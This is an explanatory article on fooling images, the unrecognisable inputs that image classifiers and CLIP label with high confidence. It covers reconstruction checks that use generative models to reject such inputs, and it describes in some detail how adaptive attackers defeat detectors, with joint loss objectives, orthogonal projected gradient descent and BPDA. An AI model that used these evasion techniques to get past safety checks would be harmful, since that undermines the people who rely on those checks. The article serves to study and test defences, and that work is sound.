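# Fooling images and reconstruction checks: when a generative model can reject them and when an adaptive attacker gets through

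## What is a fooling image, and how does it differ from an adversarial example?

A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognise as any object but that an image classifier assigns to an object class with high confidence. It may look like television static or coloured stripes, yet the classifier labels it "lion" or "starfish" with at least 99% confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) introduced the name and showed how easily such images can be made.

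One proposed defence is a reconstruction check. A generative model (a program that has learned to produce realistic images) makes the closest copy it can of each input, and the system rejects the input if the copy differs too much. The reasoning is that a fooling image has no real image near it, so the model cannot copy it well. Because this argument depends on distance, the definitions below also start from distance.

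### Confidence and distance

An image classifier is a function. It takes in a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one, and it puts out a raw score for each class on a fixed list. MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, has ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, has 1,000. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores f_1, …, f_K into positive numbers that add up to one. The number for class k is

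exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)),

and the largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence.

The formula only compares the classes with one another, so its output is not the probability that the picture shows the named object. The numbers must add up to one whatever the input is, and there is no entry for "none of these". If the top score is far enough ahead of the rest, the confidence is near 100%, whether the picture shows a lion or static.

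An image is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number: 784 for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256. The usual measure of the difference between two images is the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance in that space. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one pixel of a digit from black to white moves the image a distance of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves it 2.8 but leaves the digit legible. Even in simple cases, then, L2 distance can fail to match what people notice.

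An adversarial example is a real image changed so slightly that people still see the original class but the classifier assigns it another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. An adversarial example is therefore always very close to a real image, the one the attacker started from.

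A fooling image lies far from all real images. Some papers call it a "distal adversarial" example, and Goodfellow and colleagues call it a "rubbish class" example. A better classifier would correctly label an adversarial example, such as a doctored photograph of a lion. But a fooling image such as static has no correct label, so the best a classifier can do is decline to answer or give every class a low score.

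### The 2015 experiments

Nguyen and colleagues attacked two networks that were standard at the time: LeNet, which misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, whose top-ranked class was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet pictures. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step, it picks one of the kept images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the classifier. If the mutated image scores higher for some class than the image kept for that class, it replaces that image. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output scores, not its weights.

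The first version of the algorithm started from random noise and mutated pixel values directly, producing images that looked like static. Within 50 generations, each run had unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The algorithm did much worse on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

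The second version evolved a small mathematical function that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Functions built from components such as sines and bell curves tend to produce symmetry and repetition, so these images look like patterns. Confidence on digits again reached 99.99%. On ImageNet, median confidence rose to 88.11% with a quarter as many generations.

In the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on 50,000 real ImageNet pictures and found a median confidence of 60.3%, or 86.7% on the pictures it classified correctly. Both figures are below the patterns' median of 88.11%. A confidence threshold is therefore no defence here, because one strict enough to reject about half of the patterns would also reject more than half of the real photographs.

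The patterns had features of the classes the network assigned to them. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and when the experimenters deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that the network had learned small and middle-sized features of objects more than their overall shape, so these features could add to the evidence for a class even when the image didn't depict it.

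Their third method was gradient ascent, a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights. It computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of the chosen class, adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, it reached a probability of 99.99% with images that were still mostly unrecognisable.

Fooling images can work on more than one network. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the patterns evolved against GoogLeNet. When the experimenters averaged the scores of three networks and attacked the average, evolution still produced images that scored 90% or more for 231 classes.

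Nguyen and colleagues found that training digit classifiers on fooling images did not protect them from new ones. They added a "fooling image" class to the training data, filled it with patterns that had fooled the network, retrained, and attacked again. They went through 15 networks this way, and by the end about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence of newly evolved images ranged from 72.52% to 99.97% across the retrained networks and was 99.15% for the last.

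On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 *recognisable* pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling class, which suggests that it had learned to spot the generator's style. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this style is easier to tell from photographs than from pen strokes. Their second attack used the same generator as the first, so the large drop is little evidence that retraining would stop an attacker who switches to another kind of image.

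### Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Training adjusts a classifier's scores on the training images but puts little constraint on its scores elsewhere, which is nearly all of a space with 784 or 196,608 dimensions. The classifier still assigns every point in that space to some class, and a point deep inside a class's region can get a very high score with no training image anywhere near it. This was the leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues, who also conjectured that generative models would be harder to fool. Their schematic drawing shows the fooling images far from the training set, but they did not measure the distances.

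Goodfellow and colleagues gave a more specific account, which also covers adversarial examples. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If each pixel moves by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n. With enough pixels, this rise is large even though no pixel has changed by more than ε, and the result is an adversarial example. Moving the pixels further in the same direction keeps raising the score, but the picture soon stops looking like anything and becomes a fooling image. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train.

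*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input can drive a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, and most image networks of the period used it. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. For almost any input x, as a multiplier α grows, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each score changes at a steady rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rates in that region, one score's lead over all the others grows without limit, and the softmax turns that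 lead into confidence approaching 100%.

The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled up without limit, but pixels cannot be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the limit gives little protection in practice. They scaled up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On the digit network, the median scaling factor needed was 1.5, and 98.7% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%. The share was even higher on three networks for small colour pictures.

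Far from the training data, a classifier's confidence seems to be unpredictable, and an attacker has to search for inputs that make it reliably high. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that no search is needed. They fed 10,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever it gave any class a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. But about two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the range of a real pixel, so these inputs are not quite images. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise within the legal range, and the average confidence of an ordinary digit network was only 46.3%. When they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confident point, the average rose to 100% on all four datasets they tried.

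Special training can close part of the gap. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence even on the highest-confidence image they could find near each noise image. Average confidence under the same kind of search fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still averaged about 75% confidence on photographs of things outside those classes.

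Some classifiers do not have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each score fades as the input moves away from stored reference points, and Goodfellow and colleagues found no errors when they gave one the Gaussian noise. However, such networks generalise poorly. When the same researchers tried deeper, related networks, the ones that resisted attack could not fit even their training data well.

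### Generative models and latent codes

A classifier assigns a label to an image. A generative model learns what images of some kind look like and can produce new ones. Its generator is a function G that turns a latent code z, a fairly short list of numbers, into an image G(z). In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In an autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a code and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. The decoder serves as the generator.

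A generator's range is the set of all images it can output. For example, the decoder in the first version of Stable Diffusion builds a colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels, which is 338,688 numbers, from a latent code of 7,056. Because the code has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, the decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible pictures. To copy an input, one searches for the code whose image is closest to it, or estimates one with an encoder. The reconstruction error is the L2 distance between the input and the copy.

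Ideally, the thin slice coincides with the realistic images. Training pushes the generator in that direction, but a code that no real picture would produce still decodes to some image, realistic or not.

### How far newer models can still be fooled

AlexNet is long obsolete, and many later vision systems don't use a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns pictures and captions into vectors and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The highest possible score is 1, but pictures with well-fitting captions score only about 0.3.

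In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because real pictures reach only 0.3, an unreal one might outscore them on many captions at once. They searched for a single image whose lowest score across a list of captions was as high as possible. For the titles of ten famous paintings, gradient ascent from random pixels found an unrecognisable image that scored about 0.54 on each title, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33. For 25 ImageNet classes, one such image outscored 99.92% of the real pictures of those classes. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the pictures in the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. Someone who adds such an image to a picture library could put it at the top of the results for many searches.

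In a second attack in the same study, Freiberger and colleagues used only CLIP's scores, not its weights. They adjusted the latent code of the Stable Diffusion decoder with an evolutionary search, and the resulting image outscored 97.92% of the real ones. This result is weaker than the first, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes to use a generator to test realism, because a generator produced this fooling image.

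The study also tested defences. CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors sit in two separate clusters. Shifting the clusters towards each other cut the success rate of the existing gradient-made image from 99.92% to 3.2%, but a new image made for the shifted model reached 63.2%. A separate detector identified doctored photographs with 99.01% accuracy on test images made by the same procedure as its training images. Two newer models of the same family, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

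*SPOOF* (2025) presents a fast method that makes unrecognisable images with simple pixel operations and, like the evolutionary search of 2015, needs no access to the classifier's weights. It argues that the failure is in some respects more serious than adversarial examples, because a fooling image is essentially empty, whereas an adversarial example starts from a natural picture. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) addresses the same problem in image-text models and cites CLIPMasterPrints.

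For chat models that take a picture as input and answer in words, the evidence is about related failures. *GHOST* (2025) describes a method for making natural-looking pictures that lead a model to report an object that is not there. It succeeded in more than 28% of attempts, against around 1% for earlier methods that searched existing data, and pictures made for the open model Qwen2.5-VL also misled OpenAI's GPT-4o 66.5% of the time. These are not fooling images, because a person can see what they show. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with ordinary damage such as noise. In an example answer, the model's stated confidence fell as the damage got worse, but it stayed too high for the quality of the answers.

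Newer models have replaced all of these, and neither study deliberately searches for unrecognisable images that fool a model, as Nguyen and colleagues did. A chat model can reply "this is static", which AlexNet could not, and that ought to help with static that nobody has optimised. It may not help against a determined search, because the record of CLIP and its relatives is not encouraging.

### Searching for the highest score without an attacker

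Fooling images matter beyond security, because any system that searches for whatever a learned model scores highest is in the attacker's position, even if nobody means harm. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, was answering the claim that human values are fragile: if an AI's goals leave out one component, such as boredom, the future it prefers may be terrible. Grace argued that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong at once, yet programs that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. An AI that learned values as well as that might serve them well. Critics replied that a face generator draws *typical* faces, while a system pursuing a goal looks for the option with the highest score, and the picture that a face detector scores highest would not look human. Defenders of the analogy said that nobody generates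 faces that way, and that practical generators keep results realistic by combining a scoring model with a model of what pictures are like. One critic agreed but thought this worked by giving up some score for typicality, which loses little with faces but a good deal with plans that are supposed to achieve something new. Others objected that an AI may understand human values and still not act on them. The experiments with fooling images support the critics' point about unconstrained search against a classifier. They do not settle how well a model of realistic pictures can constrain such a search, which a reconstruction check can test on a small scale.

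## Why should a reconstruction check reject fooling images?

A forerunner of the reconstruction check is Nguyen and colleagues' conjecture that generative models would be harder to fool. An image classifier is a discriminative model, which learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X, but not how likely X is. A generative model of the joint probability p(y, X) would also give p(X), the probability of the image, by summing p(y, X) over all labels. Nguyen and colleagues expected fooling images to have a low p(X), so a system could discount the classifier's confidence when p(X) was low. They did not test the conjecture because the generative models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

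A reconstruction check also uses a generative model, but it measures a distance instead of a probability. This matters because images that look nothing like the training data can have a very high p(X).

### Why low probability is an unreliable sign

Because pixel values can vary continuously, the probability of drawing any exact image is zero. A generative model instead assigns each image a density, which is probability per unit of volume. The probability of drawing an image from some region is the density added up over the region's volume. A region with very high density can therefore have almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

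In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) compared the densities that generative models gave to familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Models trained on small pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on. The researchers warned against using density to recognise familiar inputs until this behaviour was better understood.

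A distribution's density can be highest where samples almost never fall. Suppose 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a digit image, are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, about 10^170 times as high as at a typical draw. But a typical draw lies about 28 (the square root of 784) away from that point, and the chance of landing within even half that distance is below 10^-100. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed the same explanation for images. Familiar inputs fall in the model's "typical set", which need not be where the density peaks. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), Kamkari, Ross and colleagues added that this mismatch between density and probability can arise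 around data confined to a surface with few dimensions. The mismatch would explain why models never generate the unfamiliar images that they rate so highly.

Images that get too much density tend to be simple. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) cites earlier findings that density closely follows how well an image compresses and is highest for images of a single flat colour. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found much the same in diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. When they steered the process towards high density, they got blank pictures, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its density, and stronger blur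 raised it more. Across 1,344 face pictures with different amounts of blur, the model's density estimate had a 97% correlation with the picture's information content, measured by compressed file size.

This counts against the original conjecture. Static hardly compresses, so it would probably have a low p(X). But the patterns that fooled AlexNet best are full of symmetry and repetition, so they compress well, and a test for low density is likely to be weakest against them.

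One fix is to reject densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. The 2019 typicality test does this by comparing an input's log density with the average over genuine images, and it detected the unfamiliar dataset in several of the hard cases from 2018. However, an attacker only has to match one number. Suppose a flat grey picture has a density above the average and static has one below it. If the attacker gradually fades the grey picture into static, the density must equal the average at some point, and the picture at that point is still unrecognisable. Kamkari and colleagues add a second measurement, an estimate of how many independent directions the model's images can vary in near the input. It distinguishes high-density regions that contain substantial probability from those that contain almost none, and it matched or beat the best earlier results with the same models.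 Those benchmarks used unfamiliar datasets, though, and did not include images designed to pass the test.

### Measuring a distance instead

A reconstruction check uses only the distance between the input and its copy, so it needs no density. A flat grey square, however simple, passes only if the generator can output something close to it. An unusual but genuine 4 is not penalized for being rare, as long as some latent code produces it. The check also works with a GAN, which provides no density but whose outputs can still be searched.

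The check has the faults of L2 distance, which can be large between two pictures that look alike. It also treats everything the generator can output as realistic, including images from codes that nobody would sample in normal use.

### Invert-and-Classify, step by step

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019; first version December 2017) describes the simplest form of the check, called Invert-and-Classify. It uses a generator G, a classifier C and a tolerance η. For an input x, the system does the following:

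1. It searches for the latent code whose image is closest to x. Starting from some code z, it builds the image G(z), measures the distance ‖G(z) − x‖ and repeatedly adjusts z to reduce it. This is gradient descent, which works like the gradient ascent of the 2015 attack but lowers a quantity instead of raising it. The code it ends with is z*.
2. If the reconstruction error ‖G(z*) − x‖ is η or more, it rejects x as unnatural.
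3. Otherwise it runs the classifier on the copy G(z*) and returns that label. The classifier never reads x.

The search in step 1 may not find the closest image, because the distance has many local minima as a function of the code, and a search that starts near the wrong one gets stuck there. Jalal and colleagues accept this and define z* as whatever the search returns. They don't recommend the procedure, but call it a "prop" for developing an attack, and the attack worked. The procedure is still the best place to see what a reconstruction check can guarantee, because it is simple.

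In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) deal with the valleys by restarting. In their main experiments on digits and clothing, they ran 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random codes and kept the closest result. The number of restarts greatly affected both how often the classifier labelled the copies correctly and how well the reconstruction error separated clean images from attacked ones.

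### Rejecting the input and replacing it

Invert-and-Classify does two jobs. Step 2 determines whether the system answers at all, and step 3 replaces the input with a copy. A designer can use either step without the other.

In a gate-only design, the classifier receives the original image x after the gate accepts it. Genuine images keep all their detail, so poor reconstructions do not reduce accuracy on accepted images. But the classifier also receives anything an attacker has added within the gate's tolerance.

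In its basic form, Defense-GAN replaces every input with a reconstruction and never rejects one. This makes sense against adversarial examples, where the reconstruction is meant to remove the attacker's small changes and keep the original object. It makes little sense against fooling images. If the input is static, the search still returns the closest digit it found, and the classifier still labels that digit, perhaps with high confidence. The system can reject an input only by using a separate detection rule, also proposed by Samangouei and colleagues, that flags the input as an attack when its squared reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

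In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) combined rejection and reconstruction before Defense-GAN or Invert-and-Classify appeared, and gave a reason for each. A classifier can go wrong on an input far from all genuine images, such as a picture with no digit in it, because it cannot refuse to answer. It can also go wrong on an input just outside the genuine images, because it generalises badly there. MagNet rejects the distant inputs and replaces the near ones with reconstructions. Both steps use autoencoders, which produce the reconstruction in a single pass without a search.

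Meng and Chen tested their system on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using an optimisation attack that lets the attacker demand more or less confidence in the wrong label. More confidence required larger changes to the picture. The gate missed most of the small changes, but the replacement restored the right label in those cases, and the gate caught the large changes that the replacement couldn't correct. Both were weaker against changes of intermediate size, though the system still handled more than 80% of the attacks. The attacker in this test did not take the defence into account, so the figure doesn't show how the system would do against an adaptive attacker. The results do support the more limited point that a gate works better the further an attack is from genuine images, which is relevant here because fooling images are very far from them.

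Replacing images with their reconstructions lowers accuracy on genuine images. With the full system, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Meng and Chen had set the system's three checks to reject at most 0.5%, 1% and 1% of genuine validation images, so rejections would explain at most about 2.5 points of the 3.8-point drop. The reconstructions probably caused the rest. On digits, which are easier to reconstruct, the full system lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.1%.

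For fooling images, the gate does all the work in either design, and the argument below applies to both.

### The argument and its premises

In this argument, we follow Meng and Chen and call an image real if the natural process behind the task produces it with non-negligible probability. For digits, that includes any digit people might plausibly write, whether or not it is in a dataset. The argument has three premises.

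1. Every image that the generator can output lies within a distance δ of some real image.
2. Genuine images pass the check: the search copies them with an error below η.
3. A fooling image has no real image within η + δ of it.

Suppose that the check accepts an input x. Then the search has found a code z* with ‖x − G(z*)‖ < η. By premise 1, some real image r satisfies ‖G(z*) − r‖ ≤ δ. The triangle inequality holds for L2 distance: going from x to r by way of the copy can't be shorter than going straight there. So

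‖x − r‖ ≤ ‖x − G(z*)‖ + ‖G(z*) − r‖ < η + δ.

Every accepted input is therefore within η + δ of a real image. A fooling image has no real image that close to it, by premise 3, so the check rejects it.

By the same inequality, an input at distance D from the nearest real image has a reconstruction error of at least D − δ, whatever code the search returns. With δ = 2 and η = 4, for example, the check must reject every input more than 6 away from all real images.

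This proof does not use premise 2. The premise is needed to make the check usable, because a check with η = 0 would reject every genuine image along with every fooling one. In practice, the premise holds only for most genuine images, and the fraction for which it fails is the false rejection rate.

### How much each premise carries

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. People recognise a digit after a small enough change to its pixels, so an image that nobody can recognise as a digit can't be very close to one. But the premise is about pixel distance, which agrees with human judgement only while η + δ stays low. For example, a thin 1 that is two pixels wide and twenty tall, in pure white on black, has 40 white pixels, so a completely black picture is √40, or about 6.3, away from it. The black picture is out of range of this 1 if η + δ is 6, but within range if η + δ is 7, and premise 3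 then fails for the black picture even though it shows nothing.

A reconstruction check can also reject images that people recognise easily. This is a drawback for the defender, but it doesn't undermine the argument that the check should reject fooling images. For example, swapping black and white in a pure black-and-white digit changes every pixel by 1 and moves the image a distance of 28, but people can still read it easily. A generator that has learned only white digits on black will probably copy the inverted digit badly, in which case the check will reject it.

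So the weight of the argument rests on premise 1 and on how small the defender can make η.

In theory, both can be as good as one likes. Samangouei and colleagues prove that the best possible generator of the type they use has exactly the same output distribution as the real data. Premise 1 then holds for any δ above zero. Random latent codes usually come from a bell curve, which gives every neighbourhood of codes a positive probability. If the generator is continuous, every neighbourhood of an output G(z) also has a positive probability. Because the real data have the same distribution, real images must occur arbitrarily close to G(z). Trained generators don't reach this ideal and can output images that resemble nothing in the data.

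For premise 2, Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that holds under the same ideal conditions. If the networks have enough capacity and training converges to the real distribution, the average distance from a real image to the closest generated one shrinks towards zero. A small average limits false rejections. If the average is 0.4 and the tolerance is 4, at most a tenth of real images can have a reconstruction error of 4 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.4. This assumes that the search always finds the closest generated image.

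The result about copying real images does not support premise 1. A generator that could output every possible picture, including static, would copy all real images perfectly, but the check would then accept every fooling image too. Reconstruction error on real images is easier to measure than the generator's realism, but a low error is not by itself evidence that the generator is realistic.

The defender chooses the tolerance η using genuine images. Meng and Chen set it as low as they can while keeping false rejections on a validation set under a fixed limit, which for digits was 0.1% for each of two checks. The more accurately the model reconstructs genuine images, the lower η can be. A generator that blurs fine detail makes large errors on genuine images, so the defender must either raise η or reject more of them.

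Larger pictures make this harder. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 per number amounts to an L2 distance of 1.4 on a 28 by 28 digit and about 22 on a 256 by 256 colour picture, which has 196,608 numbers. The defender has to allow that much error for faint blur across the whole photograph, but the tolerance limits only the total, so an attacker could concentrate it all in one place. A distance of 22 is enough to turn a black patch of about 13 by 13 pixels completely white. If the generator left out such a patch but copied the rest of the picture perfectly, the gate would still accept the picture.

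### A poor search cannot make a distant image look close

Gradient descent often misses the closest image, but this never makes the check accept a fooling image that it would otherwise reject. The system measures the reconstruction error between x and an image that it has actually built, so the error can be larger than the distance from x to the closest possible output, but never smaller. The drawback is that a poor search can make the error too high for a genuine digit, and the check then rejects a digit that it should have accepted.

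Any code with an error below η proves that the generator can output an image that close to the submitted picture, which is why the proof above never assumed that z* was the best code. The code could come from ten restarts, an encoder's single guess or even the person who submitted the picture, as long as the system builds G(z) itself and measures the distance. This check is easy even though finding a good code is difficult.

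A defender can therefore improve the search without weakening the guarantee. More restarts lower the errors on genuine images, which may allow a smaller η. They also lower the errors on fooling images, but not below D − δ if premise 1 holds.

The replacement step doesn't have this protection. Two codes can each give an image within η of the same input, but those images can be up to 2η apart, and the classifier may label them differently. Samangouei and colleagues also found that accuracy on attacked digits rose with the number of search steps up to a point and then fell. It fell because the copy had begun to reproduce some of the attacker's changes.

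### A worked example with noise

In the kind of static from which Nguyen and colleagues started their first evolutionary search, each pixel is an independent random value u, spread evenly between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A 28 by 28 image of such static is at a Euclidean distance of about 16.2 from any fixed image made only of black and white pixels. The squared difference at each pixel is u² if the fixed pixel is black and (1 − u)² if it is white. Both average 1/3, so over 784 pixels the squared differences add up to about 261.3, which is the square of the distance.

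The total has a standard deviation of about 8.3 across samples of static, so the distance nearly always lies between 15.4 and 16.9. A tolerance of 4 rejects such static by a wide margin.

Real digits have some grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, and grey is closer to static than black or white is. A flat grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is closer to static on average than any other fixed image. Its average squared difference from static is 1/12 per pixel, which gives a distance of about 8.1. Even a faulty generator that could output flat grey would therefore not normally get static past a tolerance of 4.

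The search picks the generator's closest image after seeing the static, but a volume estimate suggests that it is very unlikely to close the gap, even with so many images to choose from. The set of all legal 28 by 28 images is a cube of volume 1 in 784 dimensions, and static is a point picked at random from that cube. A ball of radius 5 has a volume of about 10^-105. Suppose that the latent code has 20 numbers and that a hundred positions along each are enough to place every possible output within a distance of 1 of some reference image. That makes 10^40 reference images. Any static within 4 of the generator's range would have to be within 5 of one of them, and the chance of that is below 10^-65.

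This calculation covers only randomly drawn static. An attacker can search for the rare images that lie within 4 of the generator's range, and such images exist, since the generator's own outputs are among them. The calculation can't show whether any of those images are unrecognisable, which depends on premise 1 and on the size of η + δ.

### What acceptance does not guarantee

If the premises hold, acceptance means that some real image lies within η + δ of the input. It does not mean that the classifier's label is right, because the proof does not use the classifier and would hold even if the classifier picked digits at random.

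The guarantee therefore does not cover adversarial examples, because they lie close to real images. Changing every colour value in a 256 by 256 picture by one 8-bit step moves the image a distance of only about 1.7, well within the tolerance of 22 that the blur in the earlier example would require. Samangouei and colleagues found the same limit on small pictures. When the attacker's changes were very small, their detection rule could not catch the attacks without also flagging many clean images. Replacing the input with its copy may remove some of those changes, but the copy is also only near a real image, and the classifier can mislabel it too.

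## How is a check tested against an attacker who knows about it?

Meng and Chen's attacker tried to fool the classifier and ignored the check. An adaptive attacker knows the classifier, the generator, the search procedure and the tolerance, and looks for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the check. Nguyen and colleagues' 2015 images of static and patterns are a poor test for the same reason. Their search did not favor images that a generator can copy, so a check that rejects all of theirs may still accept others that nobody has looked for.

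### The joint objective

Suppose an attacker wants an unrecognisable image to get the label t. Write p_t(x) for the probability that the classifier gives class t, and E(x) = ‖x − G(z*)‖ for the reconstruction error. The attacker's problem is to

maximise p_t(x) while keeping E(x) < η.

An adversarial example must stay within some distance ε of a chosen real image. An attacker making a fooling image can search everywhere, but the result must be unrecognisable to people, and no formula expresses that requirement.

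Gradient methods have trouble with a limit as irregular as E(x) < η. Attackers therefore usually combine the two aims into one quantity and minimise it:

−log p_t(x) + λ·E(x).

The first part falls as the classifier becomes more confident in class t, and the weight λ sets how much reconstruction error counts. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary attack that ignores the check. With a very high λ, the search finds an image the generator copies almost perfectly, whatever its class. In between, the attacker gives up some confidence for a lower error. The error only has to be below η, so replacing E(x) with max(0, E(x) − η) keeps the search from lowering the error more than the check requires.

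Adding the reconstruction term to an attack can get it past a check that would otherwise stop it. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, attacked several reconstruction checks, including a plain one in which a decoder rebuilt each digit from the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. They set the tolerance so that 5% of genuine validation images failed. A standard white-box attack made the network give every digit the wrong label the attacker had chosen, but none of the altered digits passed the check. When the attack also aimed to lower the reconstruction error, 71.2% of the digits got the chosen label and passed. On photographs of house numbers, the figure was 99.3%.

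The weight is hard to choose. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a failure they call "perturbation waste", in which the search makes an image far more acceptable to the detector than it needs to be while the classifier still labels it correctly. A weight that suits the end of a search may also be wrong for the beginning, so sometimes no fixed value works. They therefore drop the weight. At each step, their attack works on the classifier if it does not yet give a label the attacker wants, and otherwise on the detector. A second version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other aim.

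They tested this approach on four published detectors that nobody had broken. None was a reconstruction check, but the results show how wrong an evaluation can be. The figures below are for attacks that change no pixel by more than 1% of its range, against detectors set to reject 5% of genuine images.

| What the detector examines | Success in the original evaluation | Success of the better new attack |
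|---|---|---|
| Traces of decoy patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% |
| Activity in the classifier's hidden layers | at most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image first | at most 9% | 93.1% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% |

Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the second version of the attack against the detector based on neighbouring pixels, and they used their own simplified copy of the detector, so that result is less direct than the others. They also advise evaluators against applying the method blindly, because a different defence may need a different attack.

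### When the gradient is missing

All these attacks follow a gradient, which measures how the attacker's objective would change with each pixel. A defence that makes the gradient unusable can stop them without removing any of the images that would fool the system.

Suppose a system rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient ascent makes no progress. An evaluator who tried only this attack would record a perfect defence. But rounding hardly alters a picture, so a fooling image made for the classifier without rounding would probably still work.

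Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and identify three causes. A step such as rounding may have no useful derivative. The defence may use random numbers, so the gradient changes from run to run, or the computation may be so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

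A reconstruction check can have all three problems. Its decision to accept or reject is discontinuous, its search starts from random codes, and differentiating through 200 search steps is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. If a standard attack fails against such a system, that is very little evidence that the system is robust.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that were all supposed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

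When a defence has no usable derivative, an attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image forwards through the real defence, but replaces the defence with a smooth approximation when working backwards to compute the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can simply leave the image unchanged, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. The forward run must still use the real defence. Against one defence built on a generative model, using the approximation in both directions was completely ineffective.

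An attacker can easily approximate the gradient of the gate in Invert-and-Classify by holding the copy G(z*) fixed and differentiating only the distance from x to it. This gradient is exact if the generator is smooth and the search for z* has reached a local minimum, because a slight change in the code there has no first-order effect on the distance. The attacker then lowers the reconstruction error by moving the image straight towards its copy. The defender's long search gives no protection here, because the attacker never has to differentiate through it.

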